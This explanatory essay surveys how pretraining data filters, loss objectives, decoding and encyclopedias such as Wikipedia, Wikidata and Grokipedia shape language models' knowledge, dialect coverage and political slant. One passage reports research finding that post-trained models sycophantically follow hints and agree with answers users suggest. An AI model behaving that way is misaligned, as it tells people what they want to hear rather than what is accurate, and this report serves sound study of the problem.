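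In a further test on texts of known origin, 11 of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of natural conversation among speakers of African American English than to their tweets or to hip-hop lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, so a developer who wants more natural African American English in a corpus may need to find new sources as well as loosen the filters.

### Classifiers that copy a large model's grades

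The newer kind of classifier learns from grades assigned by a large language model, so developers don't need to collect examples of good text. The large model grades a sample of pages, and developers train a much smaller model to reproduce the grades, because running the large one on the entire web would cost too much. For the corpus FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B graded 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers kept pages that the small model scored 3 or higher. According to *EngGPT2*, this removed about 92% of the original corpus and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

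This classifier is still in use. *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, was trained on web text filtered with it, using a threshold of 2.75 in the first stage of training and 3.2 in the second. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues extended it and another English classifier to more than 100 languages. They translated about five million documents into English, scored the translations, and trained a new model to predict these scores from the original text. Pages in languages such as Vietnamese or Swahili can therefore be kept or discarded according to a standard of educational value developed for English.

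Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much the grades depend on style. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the corpus FineWeb-Edu is made from, and had a language model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, by about 0.4. Scores also rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

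An average increase of 0.3 matters only if it takes pages over the threshold. The paper's abstract says that the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision for about 7% of documents, but the body gives 6% for this classifier and just over 7% for one of Nvidia's. Either way, someone who wants a page in training corpora could improve its chances by changing only the presentation.

Some of the increase may be justified. A rewrite that puts scattered information into clear paragraphs may make a page more useful to a learner, and an automatic rewrite can also add or lose information. To check the grades, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people grade each of 100 documents, using the same instructions as the large model. The human scores were 0.77 points lower on average, which suggests that the small classifier learned from grades that were already too high. But the researchers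 had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

A filter for educational value also changes the range of dialects in a corpus. The dialect classifier assigned 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's documents to African American English, about a thirtieth of the share in a sample of FineWeb. The drop is unsurprising, since song lyrics, search terms and casual conversation rarely have much educational value. It may be acceptable in a corpus meant for science questions, but it is harder to defend if the model has to work for everyone who uses it.

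### What filtering gains, and whether it will last

Developers accept these side effects because filtering works. According to Sabolčec and colleagues, earlier work on two filtered corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, showed that a model trained on the selected text could match one trained on less filtered text with as little as a tenth of the tokens, and did better with the same number. Their own multilingual filter, which kept the top 10% of pages in each language, did not lower scores on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. This is evidence against the fear that English criteria erase local facts, at least the kind that appear in multiple-choice questions, but the tests do not measure whose writing the filter removed.

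However, the advantage may depend on limited computing power, since a developer who can process only a small part of the web should choose the best part. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked what happens when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

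The experiment on the smallest sample compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter, which requires common English words, kept 50.4% of the tokens, while the full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1%. With little computing power, the raw text gave the worst results, but it gave the best results once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. Larger samples required more training before the raw text beat a moderately filtered version. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, about three passes through the 2-billion-token sample, and about ten through the 10-billion-token sample.

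Mohri and colleagues found that a model with 330 million parameters eventually predicted normal text better when its training data included extra web pages with the words in random order. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". The researchers suggest that a large enough model can keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text, but that the two interfere in a small one.

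Extending the trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they project that at about 10^30 computing operations, training on unfiltered text would start to beat using a standard set of rules about language and form to filter it. That is about 2,000 times as much computation as the largest training run for which they give an estimate, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. It is also a long extrapolation from models of at most 7 billion parameters. The pool dates from before 2023 and contains little AI-generated text, and the experiments used only one common type of model, with no post-training.

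The study does not show that unfiltered training would make models fairer or more truthful. Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predicted text and checked the trends on three question-answering benchmarks. The test text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of AI-written textbooks and articles. The first two were made with the filters described above, so the results give little evidence of how well the models handle the kinds of writing that filters remove.

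The paper includes a small check of whether documents in the crawl support correct answers. For questions from four academic subjects, the researchers searched the crawl for matching keywords and had a language model judge the documents they found. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. Results for the other three subjects were similar or better. But these are textbook topics with rare technical terms, and people have little reason to publish falsehoods about them, so the balance could be very different for a disputed election or a miracle cure.

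In the theory, a model answers according to the share of relevant documents on each side, so a filter improves its answers only if it keeps a larger fraction of the correct documents than of the incorrect ones. Suppose that 800 documents are right and 200 are wrong. A filter that keeps 10% of both leaves 80 and 20, and the correct share is still 80%. If it keeps 10% of the right documents but only 5% of the wrong ones, the correct share rises to 89%. If those rates are reversed because the wrong documents are better written, the share falls to 67%. The reconstructed GPT-3 filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news, which is close to the first case, so it would do little to correct a false claim that unreliable outlets repeat.

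## How a model turns frequent text into knowledge and opinion

Even after filtering, a corpus may contain a false claim more often than its correction. The pretraining objective rewards the model for reproducing that proportion, whichever claim is true.

### Why training copies proportions

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss.

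Suppose a corpus contains many passages that ask whether lightning can strike the same place twice. In 70% of them the next word is "No", which is a myth, and in 30% it is "Yes". If the model gives "No" a probability of q, its average loss on this word is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

A model that treats the two answers as equally likely has a loss of 0.69. Raising q, the probability it gives the more common answer, to 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.61, but raising it to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.76, because each "Yes" then adds a large loss. The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), equals zero. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 99% would have a loss of 3.23.

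The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, however many answers are possible. These frequencies depend on context, so if science sites mostly answer "Yes" and collections of proverbs mostly answer "No", a model can lower its loss further by distinguishing the two kinds of page. Real models don't reach the minimum loss, because they have a limited number of parameters and many facts appear only a few times in their training text.

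### How a majority becomes unanimous

The loss does not determine how a finished system picks a word from its probabilities. If the system draws words at random according to those probabilities, it repeats the myth 70% of the time. Many systems first sharpen the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the probabilities before rescaling, and the myth's share becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. At 0.2, it is 98.6%.

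A system that always picks the most likely word, a method called greedy decoding, gives the myth every time. It would do so even if only 51% of the relevant texts repeated the myth and the other 49% corrected it.

Sharpening favours the single most common answer, so it can also make a model more accurate than its training texts. If 40% of texts give the right date for a battle and the rest are split evenly among six wrong dates, greedy decoding gives the right date every time. Sharpening does the most harm when the wrong texts all repeat the same error.

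*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current models leave out the less common answer. The researchers looked for web documents that disagree about a fact, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and kept 1,094 questions for which independent public sources supported both answers. The documents came from the part of a crawl that a quality classifier had scored low. Of 32 models, Kimi K3 did best, giving both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%.

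The number of documents supporting each account seemed to matter in different ways. Models were more likely to give at least one of the two accounts when the more common one had more documents, and more likely to give both when the less common one did. An increase of one standard deviation in the less common account's document count was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in answers that gave both accounts. These are associations because Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public corpus, since most developers do not disclose their own. Some of the less common accounts may also be wrong, in which case a model does no harm by omitting them.

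### Whether training favours the truth

Language models often answer correctly even though the web contains many errors, which might suggest that training has a built-in preference for truth. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some corpora, while in others a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

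He compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution that his error generator could produce. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. With a consistent false rule, the model gave it 48.8%, or 49.3% when he compared only solutions of equal length. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, giving the correct solution 54% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against consistent ones.

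When consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model rated the false solution more likely in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%. One type of consistent error, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, did somewhat worse against the correct solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Two experiments designed to show that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, the idea the paper's title refers to, did not support it.

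These models are tiny by current standards, and a mathematical rule is different from a rumour. Still, the results suggest that training can partly filter out errors that vary from writer to writer, such as misremembered dates, but not a popular myth, because everyone who repeats it makes the same mistake.

### Facts that few documents mention

A model can copy a proportion only if it has seen enough text to learn it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

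The document counts were rough. In a hand-checked sample, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some. To test whether the relationship was causal, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after removing every document relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, which suggests that those questions were not harder in themselves.

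More text of the same kind would not have helped much, because questions with many relevant documents in one corpus usually had many in the others too, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across five corpora. Kandpal and colleagues also estimated, by extrapolating from the BLOOM models, that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare facts.

Newer measurements suggest that this forecast was too pessimistic, although they use different questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the preceding text of a Wikipedia article. A fact counts as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, the model must name the venue of Oasis's first concert and,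 in reverse, the band that played its first concert at that venue.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but when they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts. Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering raised recall by 11 points for popular facts and 20 points for rare ones.

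*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a correct answer can have a low but nonzero probability, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, never produces it. The paper reports that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that strengthens rewarded answers, can make such facts easier to recall without teaching the model anything new. This works only if the model already gives the right answer occasionally.

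Calderon and colleagues took every fact in their test from Wikipedia, which most developers include in their training data and some repeat several times. The test therefore provides little evidence about facts that appear on one obscure page, and none about facts that nobody has put online.

### Political slant in training data and in models

Opinions are harder to count in training data than facts such as birthplaces. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the political content of training data in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, since revised). They chose three model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, because their corpora are public and don't overlap. The researchers drew random samples from five collections of training data and used all of a sixth, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers. They left sets of code and mathematics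 out of the samples where they could identify them. After they removed non-English text, each collection supplied between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
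| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Most of the text is not political, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. The imbalance is greatest in the post-training data, which developers write or select to show a model how to respond. Stereotypes, inclusion and harmful requests are prominent topics there, so some of the slant may come from examples that teach the model to decline offensive requests.

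Ceron and colleagues next compared the stances in the data with those of the models on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. For the data, they subtracted the number of documents that opposed a policy from the number that supported it, then divided by the total of the two. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one in favour of free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model answered 72 versions of every statement 30 times.

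The models mostly supported social welfare, environmental protection and minority rights, and mostly opposed free-market policies and limits on migration. The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88. For Pythia it was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

### What the correlation can support

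Each correlation uses only eight points, so the confidence intervals are wide. For Falcon 2, the estimate is 0.88 and the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The four pretraining corpora also have similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so Falcon's answers would probably correlate with Olmo's corpus about as strongly as with its own.

The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to get. Supporting four of the issues, such as expanded social welfare, is left-wing, while supporting the other four, such as restrictive migration policy, is right-wing. A corpus and a model that both lean left will tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest. Using the document counts that Ceron and colleagues give for RefinedWeb, an imaginary model that leaned left by the same amount on every issue would have a correlation of 0.91 with that corpus,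 slightly higher than Falcon's. The results are good evidence that the data and the models lean the same way, but weak evidence that models copy the finer pattern of opinion in their data.

The classifier's errors could make the ratios too high or too low. On news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which would understate the imbalance. But it also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. Web pages about football or programming should be easier to recognise as neutral, but they are so numerous that even rare mistakes matter. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of all the documents it labelled left-leaning.

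Ceron and colleagues checked the imbalance by counting documents from news outlets with a known slant. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents in the three corpora that record web addresses. The check is not fully independent, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list were left-leaning and the count included only documents that the classifier had already labelled as left or right.

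There is also no agreed ratio that would count as unbiased. A one-to-one ratio would give the two sides equal space, but it might not match the views of either voters or people who publish. The classifier's instructions defined left and right by the positions of the US Democratic and Republican parties, while the policy statements came from Europe, where the political centre is often different. Some documents labelled left-leaning, for example on climate change, may also be reporting evidence. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what their corpora contain, but do not argue for equal numbers.

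Finally, a correlation cannot show that the data caused the models' opinions. An experiment could test this by changing only the training text, but Frauen and colleagues note that retraining a model for every candidate mixture of data is often infeasible. Researchers can more easily train an existing model a little further on chosen text, such as Chinese state media.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on political text from Wikipedia and another on political text from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's chatbot Grok. They then measured how often users with different political profiles persuaded each copy. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to left-wing users, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to users on the right and radical right.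 The text must have caused this difference, since nothing else differed between the copies. But political text concentrated at the end of training may have much more influence than the same text scattered through trillions of tokens.

Training a model on one subject can change its opinions on another. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the US coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side.

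### Whether a model can learn which text to trust

A model can give some documents more weight than others. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment in which named sources, such as a fictional "TechNews", made conflicting claims about what various chatbots do. For some chatbots, the training data also included examples of their behaviour, which agreed with one source more often than the other. When the researchers asked about chatbots that had no such examples, the model gave the more reliable source's answer in every condition they tried.

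Developers can help a model tell sources apart by placing each document's web address before its text during pretraining. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the main effect is to group documents by source, and adding a suitable address to a prompt can then steer the model's answers. In the lightning example, adding a science site's address to the prompt could lead the model to answer "Yes" if it has learned to associate that answer with science sites.

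Models may also judge reliability by poor signs. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), researchers trained models on invented biographies that contradicted one another and differed in style, and the models tended to adopt the version in formal prose. This preference would make models more likely to adopt a well-written hoax, much as quality filters favour pages that look like Wikipedia. Explicit warnings do not fully solve the problem. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), some training documents began with a notice that their contents were false. The models recognised the notice when asked about it, but training on the documents still made them more likely to treat the false claims as true.

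Knowing a source's name may not help a model much when it answers a question. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much models changed their answers after a user told them what a particular source had claimed. The size of the change barely correlated with the source's popularity (0.07) or reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were better at keeping correct answers, but no better at favouring reliable sources. Part of the problem was that the models rated sources inaccurately. When asked to rate the sources first, they followed their own ratings fairly well.

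### Separating pretraining from post-training

Ceron and colleagues had data from both stages of training for only one of the three families, Olmo 3. The pretrained model already leaned the same way as the finished one, and its correlation with the data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after training on example answers. This suggests the slant begins in pretraining. However, pretrained models follow instructions poorly and answer inconsistently, which makes their opinions hard to measure.

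Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning on bias. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and finetuned each on its own set of example answers and, separately, on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, they compared answers to a neutral question about how much to allocate with answers to a version that first asked whether the figure would be above 74%. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models finetuned on the same example answers.

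Pretraining played the larger role in this experiment, which did not test political opinions and used models much smaller than current ones. The two base models differ in design as well as training data, so the data may not explain everything they passed on. The sets of example answers might have mattered more if Itzhak and colleagues had chosen them to teach opposite attitudes.

Other behaviour depends much more on post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied errors caused by hints in a question, such as agreeing with an answer that the user suggests. Pretrained models almost never followed such hints, while post-trained ones did. The pretrained models contained only a weak internal trace of the tendency, which became three to five times as strong after post-training.

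Post-training can also make a model less willing to take sides. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tested models on politicians' social media posts, the share of neutral answers rose from 3% to 22% for Gemma, from 0% to 11% for Llama and from 5% to 16% for Qwen. It is unclear whether post-training removes the opinions or only makes them less visible. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that partisan structure survives inside the model. But it also found that five patterns of internal activity it had linked to political content in the pretrained model were absent after post-training, so any partisan structure that survives must take a different form.

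Most finished chatbots still lean left on current tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played political scenarios and found that seven leaned left. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly to the right, but not significantly so. Because companies control both the corpus and the post-training, comparing their products cannot show which stage caused the difference. Such scores may also overstate how settled the opinions are. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a left-libertarian tendency in larger models but warns that this does not prove a stable ideology in every model.

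The lightning example shows how post-training could hide the effect of a majority in the corpus without removing it. After pretraining, the odds of "Yes" against "No" are 3 to 7. If post-training doubles them to 6 to 7, a system that always picks the most likely word still answers "No" every time. If it triples them to 9 to 7, the same system answers "Yes" every time. The model still gives the myth a probability of 44%, so a system that samples from its probabilities would repeat the myth in almost half of its answers.

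## Wikipedia, Wikidata and Grokipedia as knowledge bases

Unlike a pretraining program, encyclopedia editors can reject a myth no matter how many web pages repeat it. To do so, they need rules about which subjects deserve an article and which publications to trust. These rules are also a form of selection, and they affect many AI systems because developers treat encyclopedias as unusually high-quality text.

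### What Wikipedia's rules let in

Volunteers write Wikipedia in more than 300 languages, and each edition has its own version of the rules. Under the English edition's rules, every subject must meet the same standard, but the encyclopedia can still reproduce gaps in the press and scholarship it relies on.

Wikipedia's notability guideline governs whether a subject may have its own article. Several reliable publications independent of the subject must usually have covered it in some detail. They can be in any language and don't have to be online, but press releases, autobiographies and the subject's own website do not count. The guideline calls Wikipedia "a lagging indicator of notability", because a subject qualifies only after the outside world has taken notice of it.

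Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 equally accomplished scientists, and journalists and historians have written at length about 300 in the first group and 100 in the second, enough to qualify them for Wikipedia articles. If editors write articles about half of those who qualify in each group, Wikipedia will cover 150 scientists from the first and 50 from the second. The editors favoured neither group, but they reproduced the three-to-one ratio in the earlier coverage. A campaign to write the missing articles could raise the numbers to 300 and 100 at most.

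Under Wikipedia's rule on reliable sources, editors must use published material, preferably from publishers with a reputation for checking facts, and may not rely on their own experience. They also reject most blogs, social media posts and self-published books. This keeps out many hoaxes, but also much of what people know and have never been able to publish. For example, residents of Flint, Michigan, could not have added their own experience of the tap water to an article until a newspaper or researcher had reported it.

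Wikipedia editors judge the reliability of sources case by case. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, give the example of a government source that may be biased but still reliable on the government's own position. English Wikipedia has stricter standards for medical articles. Editors of some language editions work under the same sourcing rule but have few freely available news and scientific sources in their own language.

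The third rule requires a neutral point of view (NPOV). Articles must represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources, not among the public or Wikipedia's editors. Wikipedia's reference population is therefore the literature that its editors consider reliable. The rule prevents an article about the Earth from treating a flat Earth as a serious possibility. But if the reliable sources share a blind spot, an article that follows the rule perfectly will have it too.

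### How encyclopedias reach AI systems

When developers repeat Wikipedia in their training data, an article repeated five times has about as much influence on the model as five separate pages with the same wording. One omission by an editor can therefore outweigh several web pages that mention the missing fact. Wikipedia also affects which other pages enter a corpus when developers use it as an example of good writing for their quality filters.

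AI systems can also consult Wikipedia when they answer. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, cites an analysis of more than 5,000 prompts in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited or paraphrased Wikipedia for 58% of factual questions and requests for definitions. The figure includes answers that repeated an article from memory as well as those that looked one up, so it does not show how often the systems consulted the site.

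Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, is a knowledge graph with more than 100 million items. It stores facts as statements that a program can search, such as "Marie Curie – occupation – physicist". *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, lists search engines, recommendation systems and question answering among the uses of such graphs. Many of Wikidata's volunteers don't know how others use their contributions, and few edit outside their own areas of interest.

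### Who is in Wikidata

On 6 August 2026, Kronk downloaded the records of all 6,505,428 people in Wikidata and compared their characteristics with those of the world's population.

| Characteristic | People with usable data | Finding among the data | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80.3% | 28.7% women | 50% |
| Citizenship | 38.3% | About 53% Western Europe and North America | 14% |
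| Birthplace, urban or rural | 28.3% | 2.5% rural | 27.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.23% | 75.5% not heterosexual | 12% |
| Ethnic group | 1.2% | 22.4% African American | None |

Kronk gives the share of women among people in Wikidata a margin of error of only 0.04 percentage points, but this margin ignores the fifth of people whose gender is not recorded. Women would make up 23% of the total if all of those people were men and 43% if all were women, so they are a minority whatever the missing genders are.

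The citizenship figure is much less certain. If the 53% of citizenship statements corresponds to 53% of the people who have such a statement, the true share for Western Europe and North America could be from 20% to 82%. Even the lowest value exceeds these regions' 14% share of the world's population.

The data on sexual orientation cannot support any estimate. Three-quarters of the people with a recorded orientation are not heterosexual, probably because of reporting bias, since editors seldom think to record that someone is heterosexual. Kronk's statistical models also suggested that the data on orientation and ethnicity are missing not at random, though Kronk acknowledges that the models can't prove it.

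Kronk could not classify 508,270 birthplaces, often because Wikidata had no coordinates for them. If villages are more likely than cities to lack coordinates, the study undercounts rural birthplaces that editors recorded.

Comparing Wikidata with the world's population also requires care, since Wikidata includes people from every period of history, mostly those with some public role. Kronk found no women among its Catholic priests, because the Church does not ordain women. The 11.2% share of women among physicists is harder to interpret, because it reflects past discrimination in physics as well as any neglect by the press and by editors.

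Kronk's single-author study contains some inconsistent figures. In the abstract, 18.2% of items have non-English descriptions, but the results give 44.5% for German descriptions alone. In the results, 18.2% is the share of people whose names are available in Hindi. The paper also describes Western European and North American citizenship as over-represented 5.5 times, although 53% is only 3.8 times 14%. Coverage of some large languages is still clearly low, with Hindi descriptions for 8.4% of people and Swahili descriptions for 1.8%.

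### From a missing statement to a wrong answer

Suppose Wikidata contains three women physicists from Kenya, but editors have recorded citizenship for only two of them. A user asks an AI system how many Kenyan women physicists there are. The system turns the question into a search for every person whose gender is female, occupation is physicist and citizenship is Kenyan. Only two people have all three statements, so the system wrongly answers two. If editors had recorded citizenship for none of the three, the search would find no one.

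In Wikidata, a missing statement means that the fact is unknown, not that it is false. But a search for women physicists from Kenya returns the same empty list whether there are none or nobody has entered their citizenship, and a system that doesn't account for this will report that there are none. This error is more likely when a question has several conditions. If gaps in the data on gender, citizenship and birthplace were unrelated, only 9% of the people in Wikidata would have usable data on all three. The real figure is probably higher because famous people tend to have more complete records, which also means that searches miss obscure people most often.

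Some systems try to fill such gaps by predicting missing statements. A training program represents each item and property as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts the numbers until true statements score higher than false ones. In one common method, adding the numbers for "occupation" to those for Marie Curie should give a result close to the numbers for "physicist". When a statement is missing, the system suggests the value with the best score.

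These predictions can reproduce the graph's imbalances. In Kronk's data, women are 81.4% of nurses and 11.2% of physicists, so a woman's odds of being a nurse rather than a physicist are about 35 times a man's. An embedding that has learned this pattern may predict that a woman physicist whose occupation is missing is a nurse. Ripoll and colleagues cite a study by Bourli and Pitoura that found systematic gender bias in Wikidata embeddings and proposed a way to reduce it. Fisher and colleagues also used Wikidata to develop methods for removing bias from embeddings.

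The pattern is partly accurate, since most nurses are women. Ripoll and colleagues also mention research in which Wikidata reflected real-world gender diversity while Wikipedia amplified the imbalance. Removing all gender information from an embedding could therefore make predictions based on it less accurate on average. But a prediction based on gender cannot replace a fact about a particular person, and it does the most harm if someone adds it to the graph as a fact.

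### The dispute over Wikipedia's political slant

Critics have long accused Wikipedia of favouring the political left. One of the main pieces of evidence is a 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises Rozado's finding that articles tended to describe right-wing public figures somewhat more negatively than left-wing ones. Vlahos and colleagues also cite research that traces bias to the editors, who are disproportionately Western, young, white and male, and to sources written by similar people.

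Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left more than 20 years ago, objects to its current neutrality rule. His 2002 draft told editors to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and never to imply that one side was correct. The current rule covers only views published by reliable sources. If editors reject conservative outlets more readily than liberal ones, an article can follow this rule and still lean left.

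Johnson and colleagues, four of whom work for Wikipedia's host, the Wikimedia Foundation, reply that neutrality never meant equal praise for both sides, since an article may be negative because its sources are. If one party had more corruption scandals in a given decade, a fair summary of the reporting would be harsher on its politicians. They also cite research showing that bias in English Wikipedia's articles on US politics fell steadily over the site's first ten years. Other work has found less bias in articles with more revisions, which suggests that editors correct one another.

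The evidence supports a modest difference in tone in Wikipedia's political articles, but there is no agreement on its cause. Measuring sentiment can't show whether the difference comes from editors, their sources or the politicians' conduct. Johnson and colleagues recommend comparing articles with their sources, but this tests only whether editors summarised the sources fairly, not whether they chose them fairly. Testing their choice of sources would require ratings of publications by people not involved in Wikipedia, and critics could dispute those ratings too.

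The dispute intensified in June 2026, when Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors accused him of canvassing his 90,000 followers on X to support a proposed project on intellectual diversity. In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Sanger blamed a small clique of anonymous administrators and presented the ban as a response to his attempts at reform. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* defends the decision and points out that proposing the project was not itself an offence, but concedes that settling disputes on Wikipedia takes much skill and patience. This may give experienced editors an advantage over newcomers, whatever their politics, but the ban is not evidence of whether the articles are slanted.

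### What Grokipedia took from Wikipedia

On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk had called an extension of "legacy media propaganda". The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the articles.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within three days of its launch. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, though the two did the study independently. They found that Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but that the matching articles on Wikipedia received 69% of its page views. Grokipedia's readers were therefore getting mostly popular subjects.

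Of the Grokipedia articles, 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. To measure the overlap, Triedman and Mantzarlis split every article into passages, used a small AI model to represent each passage's meaning as numbers, and compared these with the numbers for the matching Wikipedia article. The average similarity score was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest, where 1 means that two passages are essentially the same. Passages about the same subject can score highly even if their wording differs, so the scores aren't percentages of copied text. But some articles without the notice did contain verbatim copies, including the one on India's Mejia Thermal Power Station, which repeated Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

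A model that rewrites Wikipedia inherits many of its gaps. A person who never had enough press coverage for a Wikipedia article is unlikely to appear in an encyclopedia that starts from Wikipedia's most-read pages. Agreement between Wikipedia and Grokipedia also often doesn't confirm a claim, because Grokipedia may have taken it from Wikipedia.

Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ more in the sources they cite. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable make up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while those rated as generally unreliable make up 2.9% of Wikipedia's and 5.4% of Grokipedia's. At least one source from Wikipedia's blacklist appears in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cites neither.

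This comparison favours Wikipedia, because its own editors made the ratings. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated it with ratings from outside Wikipedia. Sources with high scores made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sources in the lowest group were three times as common on Grokipedia, but they made up 0.03% of its citations. Each set of ratings leaves most of the sources unrated.

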